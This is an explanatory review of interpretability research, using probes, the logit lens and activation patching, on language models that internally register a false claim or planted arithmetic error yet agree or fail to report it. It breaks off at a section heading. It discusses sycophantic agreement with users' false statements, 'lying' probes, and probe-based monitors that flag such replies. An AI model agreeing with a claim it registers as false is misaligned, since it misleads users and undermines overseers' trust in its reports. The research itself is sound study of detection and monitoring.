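# Language models that register an error internally and do not report it: evidence from probing the residual stream across layers

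## What it means for a model to register an error and not report it

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the chatbot agrees. The same chatbot may well give the correct answer, Canberra, when someone simply asks. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. The reply alone does not show how the model produced it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, compute each word of a reply through many layers of intermediate numbers, and those numbers may differ between true and false claims even when the model agrees with both.

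*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a study of twelve models, describes two ways a model might come to agree with a user's false claim. In blind agreement, the model has learned to please the user, and nothing inside it distinguishes the false claim from a true one. In "registered but overridden" agreement, the model internally registers the claim as false, but later computation produces agreement anyway.

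A model that agrees with a false claim because it doesn't detect the error needs better knowledge, but more facts would do little for a model that detects the error and agrees anyway. To fix the second model, developers would have to change how its knowledge affects its answers. They could also monitor it with software that flags any reply endorsing a claim that its activations mark as false.

In at least one possible intermediate case, a user's opinion keeps the model from ever computing the verdict it would have reached from the question alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, interpret part of their evidence from multiple-choice questions this way. The model's weights would still contain the knowledge, but in that conversation there would be no verdict for the opinion to override.

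### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, whose internal activations anyone can inspect. Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on the strongest commercial systems.

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is typical of the smaller models in this literature.

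Each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the sum for the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running total as the residual stream, now the standard term. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) is the output of a small neural network that works on each token position separately. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its own result to the stream. They can copy only from the current position or earlier ones, so information from the whole prompt can come together only at its last token. Researchers take many of their measurements there for that reason.

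After the final layer L, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. The output margin is the difference between the logits for two possible answers, such as YES and NO.

This additive design allows a gap between the internal state and the answer. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and that the output matrix interacts mostly with a small fraction of the available dimensions. A marker of falsehood could therefore enter the stream at layer 12 and remain to the end, in directions that have little effect on the score for YES.

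### Linear probes and AUROC

An activation, for present purposes, is the vector at one layer and one token position. To find out whether activations carry a label such as true or false, researchers run the model on many statements whose labels they know, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and fit a simple classifier to them. This classifier is the linear probe. The usual form is logistic regression, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies to the residual stream:

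P(false | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and b, and uses σ to map the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe changes w and b but not the language model. The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction when the labels are true and false.

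The probe needs to be simple because a large classifier might work out the answer itself from information in the activations, whereas a linear one can do little more than detect a distinction the model has already drawn. Even a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit the noise in a few hundred statements, so only its results on new statements count. The results also depend on which token is probed. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions by Mistral-7b-instruct. On the measure explained next, a probe at the last generated token scored 0.71, and a probe at the words containing the actual answer scored 0.85.

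That measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe for falsehood gives three false claims the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true claims 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each false claim with each true one gives six pairs, and the false claim scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

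Accuracy on the same five claims is worse, at three out of five, because a cut-off of 0.5 misclassifies the claims scored 0.4 and 0.6. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it is useful when a probe separates the classes well but its scores are all too high or too low.

### Registering and reporting

As a working definition, a model *registers* an error if a linear probe can decode the label "false" from its activations clearly better than chance, on statements not used to fit the probe. It *reports* the error if the label can be recovered from its answer. If the false statement is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "No, the capital is Canberra" reports the error and "Yes, that's right" does not. A reply such as "Sydney is certainly the best-known city there" is hard to score, so experimenters often make the model choose between single words or letters.

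Under this definition, whether a model registers errors depends on a set of claims rather than a single one. A high score for the Sydney claim is weak evidence until the probe has ranked many other false claims above true ones. The definition does not require that any later part of the network use the label, or that a user push for the wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues, for example, found cases in which the correct answer to a question could be identified from a model's activations even though the model consistently generated an incorrect one.

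Neither "register" nor "report" implies awareness or intent. Paper titles in this field use words like "know" and "lying" more freely. Pandey, for example, uses "lying" in a mechanistic sense, for a linear signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or purpose. Some critics dispute even this more modest reading, because a probe may track something that merely accompanies falsehood in the statements it was trained on.

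### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples. The logit lens needs none, because it reuses the model's own output step. Normally the model computes its prediction from the final layer:

prediction = softmax(Norm(h(L)) · W)

Norm rescales the vector, W is the output matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The lens replaces h(L) with an earlier vector, h(l), and keeps the rest of the formula the same. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if later layers added nothing more. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens to the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. For the Sydney claim, a researcher would compare the scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer and look for the layer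 where "Yes" starts to score higher.

These curves can mislead because later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked word. Training also doesn't push early layers to store information in the format that the output matrix decodes. A refinement called the tuned lens therefore fits a small correction for each layer before applying the matrix.

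The lens and the probe can give different results. A probe can use any direction in the vector, including directions with no effect on the next word, while the lens shows only what the output matrix would convert into words. Suppose that at layer 15 a probe separates false claims from true ones and the lens shows no preference for "No". That layer then encodes whether a claim is false, but in a form that would not produce a correction if the computation stopped there.

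### Activation patching

Probes and lenses leave the computation untouched, so they cannot show that the answer depends on what they pick up. Activation patching can, because it changes an activation and measures what happens to the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
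2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the model answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the clean run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information that matters for the choice. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the movement with the logit difference, LD, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome":

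effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

For example, if the value is 4 for the clean run, −4 for the corrupted run and 2 for the patched run, the effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Researchers repeat the patched run for every layer and position, or for every attention head, to map where the effect is large.

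Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that what patching tests depends on its direction. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If an answer requires two heads at once, restoring only one does not restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one restores the answer, and corrupting only one does not break it.

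Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum reveals components that respond differently to the two landmarks and misses any that respond to both alike. For sycophancy, a natural pair is the same question with and without the user's wrong opinion.

Two related interventions, ablation and steering, do not require a second prompt. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting an activation to zero or to its average. It is less precise than patching because it removes everything the activation carried. Other attention heads also sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes the removed part look less important than it was. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour.

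### Early work on reading truth from hidden states

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looks for what models know "distinct from what they say". The researchers turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one for each answer, and fitted a linear probe without labels. They trained the probe only to give the two statements probabilities of truth that added up to one, with the smaller close to zero. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. In a test closer to the Sydney case, the researchers placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models withstood the misleading examples,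 so the evidence for this gap comes largely from one model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later constructed settings in which unsupervised probes of this kind predicted some other prominent feature of the text instead of the model's knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, labelled true or false. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Average accuracy was highest at layer 20 of 32 for OPT-6.7b (71%) and layer 16 of 32 for LLaMA2-7b (83%), and dropped to 64% and 71% at the last layer. When the researchers showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it to judge a sentence, it was right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. That fits the definition of registering an error without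 reporting it, but OPT-6.7b had no training as an assistant and may just have been bad at questions in that format. The classifier was also a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its success does not establish that the label was *linearly* decodable.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested linearity and causal influence together, on LLaMA-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They began by patching between "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the same sentence about Toronto, each followed by a request to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. In the 13-billion model, activations at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, strongly affected the label, and the researchers took these as the likely place for a verdict on the whole statement. There they computed a direction by plain subtraction:

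θ = mean activation of true statements − mean activation of false statements

If a model uses the direction θ that a probe has found, adding θ to the activations of a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark scored this effect from 0, for no shift, to 1, for a false statement that the model labels TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when applied to sentences about Spanish vocabulary. The direction that logistic regression found in the same training data scored 0.33, even though the two probes classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the particular direction the probe has found.

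Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were merely detecting plausible text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, even though "France" is the most likely country to end the sentence. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where, as in this example, likely statements tended to be false, so plausibility alone cannot explain the truth probes' success. But Marks and Tegmark could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", because they had used only simple and uncontroversial statements. Those two labels would differ on a popular mistake, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

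## Probing layer by layer for errors planted in arithmetic

Probes trained on simple factual statements can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe. Arithmetic largely avoids this problem, because a program can compute the right answer and a researcher can plant an error whose exact form is known. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted such errors and probed every layer of four open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to see where the errors become detectable. The probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, but the models expressed almost no doubt in their replies.

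That looks like the model registered an error and did not report it. But much of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, which is that a probe may be able to tell the clean and corrupted prompts apart just because they contain different digits.

### How the experiment works

A program generated 500 base problems of two to four steps each from twelve templates, on topics such as percentages, rates, geometry and compound interest. For each problem, Goel and colleagues made one clean trace and one to three corrupted traces, in which one step has a wrong answer and later steps carry the wrong number forward. This gave 1,400 traces, 900 of them corrupted.

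The errors are of five types. Suppose a step calculates the number of pencils in 12 boxes of 15, which is 180. An off-by-one error gives 181, a wrong operator gives 27 (12 + 15), and a magnitude error gives 1,800. The other two types are a wrong unit, such as hours instead of minutes, and a wrong percentage base, such as 80% where the problem requires 20%.

For the probes, the researchers paired two contexts from the same problem. Both have the same question and the same final request for the next step, and they differ only in the answer to the previous step, which appears in the conversation as if the model had given it. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning which problems are hard.

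The researchers saved the residual stream at every layer, including layer 0, the token embeddings before any layer has run. They then reduced the vectors of the T tokens in the prompt to a single vector a, in two ways:

last-token pooling: a(l) = h_T(l)

mean pooling: a(l) = (h_1(l) + … + h_T(l)) / T

They rescaled each number in a to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, then fitted a separate logistic regression for each layer and kind of pooling. They scored each regression with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the traces into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They called the layer with the highest average AUROC the "best layer".

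The probing results come from 258 traces per model, far fewer than the full dataset contains. That number is consistent with 86 problems in three versions: clean, corrupted, and corrupted with a request for a confidence score. Goel and colleagues treat the plain corrupted version as the main one for probing. But if the training set also included the third version, a probe could identify half the corrupted traces from the request alone, because no clean trace includes it.

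### What the probes found at each layer

With last-token pooling, every model scores exactly 0.500 at layer 0. Scores rise by between 0.38 and 0.41 at layer 1, then climb more slowly to peaks above 0.98. Qwen3-4B appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Best layer (last token) | Depth | AUROC, last token | AUROC, mean pooling |
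|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 28 | 39% | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 61% | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 64% | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 19 of 36 | 53% | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the table, the largest model peaks earlier than all three Qwen variants, which does not support Goel and colleagues' claim that the peak moves deeper as models grow. The peak's location also varies between analyses. For Qwen2.5-3B it is layer 22, 26 or 27, with scores between 0.991 and 0.995. When scores are this close, small sampling differences can determine which layer scores highest.

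### Is the signal computed or copied?

The experiment's design guarantees the AUROC of 0.500 at layer 0. In these models the layer-0 vector depends only on the token itself, and the last token is the same in both contexts, so the probe gives both the same score and every pair is a tie. Goel and colleagues infer from the 0.500 that the signal comes from computation and not from the identity of the tokens, but the layer-0 result would be the same whatever the model computed afterwards.

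The jump at layer 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single layer of attention heads can copy the digits of the planted answer to the last token. A probe at that token can then learn that digits such as "181" or "1,800" tend to go with the label "corrupted", even if the model has not compared them with 12 × 15.

At layer 0, mean pooling averages the bare embeddings of all the tokens, which roughly captures which tokens occur but not their order. No layer has run, so no token has any information about its neighbours. The probe still reaches about 0.91, probably because it can infer the label from the wording. Goel and colleagues instead attribute the score to the average including tokens that come after the network has processed the corruption, which can't be right at layer 0 because the network hasn't processed anything yet. The last-token score of 0.88 to 0.91 at layer 1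 is about what one would expect if the first layer had merely copied a blend of the embeddings to the end of the prompt.

That leaves the rise from about 0.91 to 0.99 to explain, which is much smaller than a rise from 0.5. It may reflect a comparison between the planted answer and the sum, but it may also reflect better access to whole numbers, which later layers can assemble from separate digits.

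In one control, the grouped test, the researchers kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, so the probe was never tested on a problem it had seen in training. Detection changed by at most 0.003. This rules out memorisation of specific problems as the explanation for the probe's success. However, new problems from the same templates contain the same kinds of telltale digits, so the test does little to rule out that the probe relies on surface text.

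The held-out-type test is more informative. The researchers trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. Its lowest score in any model was 0.916, and it scored 1.00 on wrong units and magnitude errors in every model. It scored between 0.916 and 0.992 on off-by-one errors, such as an answer of 181, which a probe that had only learned to flag extra zeros would miss. Goel and colleagues treat this result as their best evidence for an abstract representation of corruption, and it does rule out a separate signature for each type.

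The test might not rule out a cue that several error types share. The templates draw prices, rates and percentages from fixed lists. If those lists consist mostly of round numbers, correct answers will tend to be round too, and errors of several types will produce values that rarely occur in the clean traces. The researchers also pooled the clean traces across the splits, which may have introduced a technical flaw. If the same clean traces were used for both training and testing, a probe with thousands of weights would already have fitted them, so it would give them very low scores and rank almost any new trace above them.

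The signal for a planted error is mostly present after one layer, but a model's own mistakes can become detectable much later. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, add three-digit numbers, and trained probes to predict whether the first digit of its answer would be right. At layer 5, probes could already recover the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but predictions of correctness stayed near chance in the early layers and passed 90% accuracy only in later ones. When the model solved word problems step by step, these predictions stayed near chance until about layer 15. The inputs were readable long before the error was, as expected if later layers compute something the probe needs.

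### Controls for a probe's score

A text-only baseline would address the question most directly. The researcher trains a classifier on the prompt's words and digits, with no access to the model, and compares its score with the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's score as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it exceeds the strongest baseline, which may be a text classifier or always guessing the most common label. If the averaged embeddings stand in for the text classifier, the probe's margin on Qwen2.5-3B would be about 0.08.

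Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can overturn its result. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while a linear probe on the same models was right about 47% of the time. A classifier that used only word and character counts reached an AUROC of 0.789, against a median of 0.718 for the probes, and adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. The activations carried the claim's vocabulary, which predicted the grade, so the probe's higher accuracy does not show that the models registered the strength of the evidence without reporting it.

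In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identify the kind of reasoning step a model is carrying out beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. They did not beat it on steps that break a problem into parts, where stock phrases reveal the label. Even beating a classifier based on word counts is limited evidence, because a text classifier that could do the arithmetic, such as multiplying 12 by 15, could label every planted error without using a language model.

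A different baseline comes from running the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model. Such a network has learned nothing about films, but it still passes on information about the words it receives. For planted errors, this baseline would directly check the jump at layer 1. If random attention heads produced most of it, the jump would show little more than that information about the text had moved to the last token.

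Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a task such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language model could encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which word went with which label. They defined selectivity as

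selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving it a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. In ELMo, the model studied, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A layer can score higher because word identity is easier to recover there, which matters for any claim about the layer where an error becomes readable.

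Belinkov (2021) points out in a review, *Probing Classifiers*, that controls that assign random labels to single words don't transfer easily to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one adaptation. Its probes predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning, patched into another run, will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for planted errors might shuffle the labels among answers with the same length and final digit.

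### Choosing the layer on separate data

Trying every layer and reporting the best one biases the result upwards. Suppose every layer had a true AUROC of 0.70 and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 36 estimates would then average about 0.74. In practice, estimation errors are similar in neighbouring layers, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

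The remedy is nested cross-validation. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, chose the layer by cross-validation inside the training data, refitted the probe there, and scored it once on held-out data. This procedure selected layer 30 in 16 of 50 random splits, layer 29 in 13, and one of six other layers in the rest, so a single split would have falsely suggested a definite peak.

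The size of the bias varies between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured it in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, and in 9 of 36 comparisons it changed whether an earlier layer beat the output layer. The figures for language models are smaller. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), probes for the spelling of words gained between 0.001 and 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used nested cross-validation to choose the number of dimensions in a correctness probe. Ordinary cross-validation gave a result 0.005 higher than the nested version for one model and 0.026 lower for another.

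Goel and colleagues selected their best layers using the same cross-validation scores that they report, which can inflate those scores. A bias of 0.02 could not raise a chance-level score to 0.98, so this does not undermine the detection result. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the peak lies between 39% and 64% of the way through the network. Their descriptions of the grouped test are also inconsistent about whether they chose the layer inside the grouped folds or kept the choice from the earlier analysis.

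### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

A monitor that detects planted errors would be most useful if it also revealed which of them will spoil the final answer. Goel and colleagues measured the two abilities separately:

detection AUROC = P(score of a corrupted trace > score of a clean trace)

failure AUROC = P(score of a degraded trace > score of another corrupted trace)

A corrupted trace counts as *degraded* if the model gets the final answer wrong with the planted error and right without it. At the layer where the probe best detects errors, its AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.47 and 0.53 in all five variants. The researchers present the drop from above 0.98 for detection to about chance for predicting failure as their central result.

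The probe's training partly explains its failure AUROC. The probe learned to give every corrupted trace a high score, whether or not the model later recovered. Failure AUROC compares corrupted traces only with each other, and these all have the same training label, so the probe was not trained to rank them.

The definition of failure explains more, because a problem can count as degraded only if the model solves it without the planted error. Without any planted error, the models reached the right final answer on only 23% to 31% of problems, which is low for arithmetic of two to four steps and suggests that something in the prompts or the scoring may have lowered the results. Qwen3-4B solved 25 of 86 problems (29.1%). The other 61 can't count as degraded, so they go into the comparison group with the problems on which the model overcame the planted error.

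The comparison group therefore consists largely of wrong answers. With the planted error, Qwen3-4B got 24 of the 86 problems right and 62 wrong. If 10 of the 62 were degraded, the comparison group contains 52 wrong answers and 24 right ones. An ideal signal that gives every wrong final answer a 1 and every right one a 0 would rank the degraded traces above the 24 right answers and tie them with the 52 wrong ones, so its failure AUROC would be (24 + 26) / 76, or about 0.66. The reported accuracies allow from 1 to 25 degraded problems, and over that range the ideal signal scores between 0.64 and 0.70. In thinking mode, where only one answer was right with the error in place, it would score about 0.51.

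A failure AUROC near 0.5 is weak evidence that the activations contain no information about failure. It shows that the corruption probe doesn't rank degraded traces above the rest, but even a perfect predictor of wrong answers would get a mediocre score on this measure. A fairer test would keep only the problems the model solves when the context is clean, and train a second probe to predict the outcome.

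In other studies, probes trained on the outcome do predict it, as Sun and colleagues found for addition. Di Cicco probed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's activation at the last token of each of 444 programming problems, before the model had written any code, to predict whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the activations. But length is only one sign of a hard problem, so the probe may well track task difficulty rather than anything like a detected mistake.

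Goel and colleagues also tested a preregistered hypothesis that the persistence of an error signal across the steps of a problem predicts failure better than the signal's highest value. Neither measure separated degraded traces from the others. Both measures use the same probe and definition of failure, so they share the same weaknesses.

### Uncertainty, stated confidence and thinking mode

A planted error might also change the model's output probabilities, which can be measured without a probe. Goel and colleagues computed six measures of uncertainty from the model's output, including entropy (how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens), the gap between the two most likely tokens, and the average log-probability of the generated tokens. The best of these detected planted errors with an AUROC of 0.574 to 0.694, depending on the model.

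The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it had thousands of adjustable weights and labelled examples to fit them with, while each uncertainty measure was a single unfitted number. Peak entropy, the highest value over the reply, scored exactly 0.500 for both detection and failure in both Llama models, which is what ties would produce and may mean that the measure did not vary. In thinking mode it scored 0.308, a modest signal in the reverse direction, with corrupted traces tending to have lower peak entropy than clean ones.

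The wording of the models' replies was even less informative. With thinking mode off, no model hedged in any of its 258 replies. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave very high or very low scores, and they were wrong about as often in both cases. Asking for the score did not improve any model's accuracy.

With thinking mode on, Qwen3-4B solved only 12.8% of the clean problems, compared with 29.1% without it. On corrupted problems its accuracy was 1.2%, compared with 27.9%, even though the average reply grew from 18.4 tokens to 89.5. An average of 89.5 tokens leaves little room for written reasoning, so a cap on length may have cut some replies short. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, which Goel and colleagues interpret as an internal signal that persists while the output deteriorates. But the two modes share the same weights and differ only in the template around the prompt,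 so a probe on the prompt reads nearly the same computation in both. The two modes' scores are identical in the grouped and held-out-type tests.

### Acting on the probe's signal

Goel and colleagues then used the probe as a live monitor. Whenever its score passed a threshold, they applied one of three interventions, up to three times per problem:

- **Reprompt** adds a fixed instruction to recheck the work.
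- **Replace prior** deletes the previous step and has the model generate it again.
- **Branch and pick** samples several candidates for the next step, normally four, and keeps the one with the lowest error score from the probe.

The table gives results for 65 corrupted traces on Qwen2.5-3B. Each cell contains the number of wrong answers the intervention corrected, followed by the number of right answers it made wrong.

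| Planted error | Traces | Reprompt | Replace prior | Branch and pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Magnitude | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operator | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

The recheck instruction changed nothing. Replacing the previous step had a net gain of five answers, against three for branch and pick, but it broke 16 correct answers. Branch and pick broke only one, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four and broke none. Goel and colleagues prefer branch and pick because it breaks so few correct answers. But so few answers changed that the advantage could disappear in a second run, and new samples change some answers regardless of how a candidate is picked. A comparison with picking a candidate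 at random would isolate what the probe contributes.

Sun and colleagues had somewhat more success by prompting the model. Their detector flagged 178 wrong steps in worked solutions. When asked to redo just the flagged step, the model corrected up to 11.8% of them, about 21 steps. The most effective wordings of this request left all 22 falsely flagged steps intact.

After the model regenerated the previous step, the probe crossed its threshold on 32% to 39% of traces, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. Goel and colleagues infer from this that the signal is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But accuracy had little room to rise. They report that planted errors lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points in the models without thinking mode, and their figures for Qwen3-4B differ by only 1.2 points. Even a perfect repair of the context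 could hardly have raised accuracy above the 23% to 31% that the models achieved on clean problems.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can decode information that the model does not use, which Belinkov attributes to the order of training. Researchers train the language model first and then fit the probe to its saved activations, so the probe's success depends only on what those activations contain.

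In a small, fully controlled experiment, a probe could decode information that the models did not need to perform their task accurately. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read from the residual stream how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing that information did not reduce accuracy on those versions, but blocking only the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that the information still helps the attention head find the opener.

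Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split inside a single truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a sum of many separate features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

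In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that affected the model's answers changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not increase. The model used these features in choosing its answer, but they did not control whether it was honest. Removing them pushed it towards "False" whether or not the statement was true.

Goel and colleagues claim only that planted errors are decodable, and they leave activation patching to future work. Their paired contexts suit patching well, but patching the last-token activation would transfer the correct number along with any information about whether it is correct. A changed answer would therefore not by itself show that the model checks the sum. Showing that would require finding the components that compare an answer with its sum, as work on circuits for checking arithmetic tries to do.

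## Arithmetic checks that run before the sum is computed

One way to check a worked addition is to add the numbers again and compare the total with the stated result. Another, which takes less computation, is to see whether the numbers in the text agree with each other. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) searched for the components that do this checking in four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They found that the models rely heavily on the second method, although all four can do the addition.

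### One error, stated once or twice

A program filled eight templates with names, objects and numbers. In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. A worked solution follows, and the prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", which the model completes with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The two starting numbers are single digits with a two-digit sum, and every planted error is another number from 10 to 19.

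The researchers put the error in one of three places:

- **Result only:** "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."
- **Final answer only:** "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."
- **Both:** "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

A model earned credit for a pair of solutions, one faulty and one correct, only if it rejected the faulty one and accepted the correct one. A model that always answered "valid" would score 0%, and one that guessed at random on each solution would score 25%.

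| Model | Error in result only | Error in final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Repeating the error makes the solution internally consistent, and accuracy drops sharply. The mathematics model is the most accurate of the four when the numbers differ and the least accurate when they match. Qwen-2.5-1.5B fails on repeated errors mainly because it labels the faulty solutions "valid".

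### Edge attribution patching

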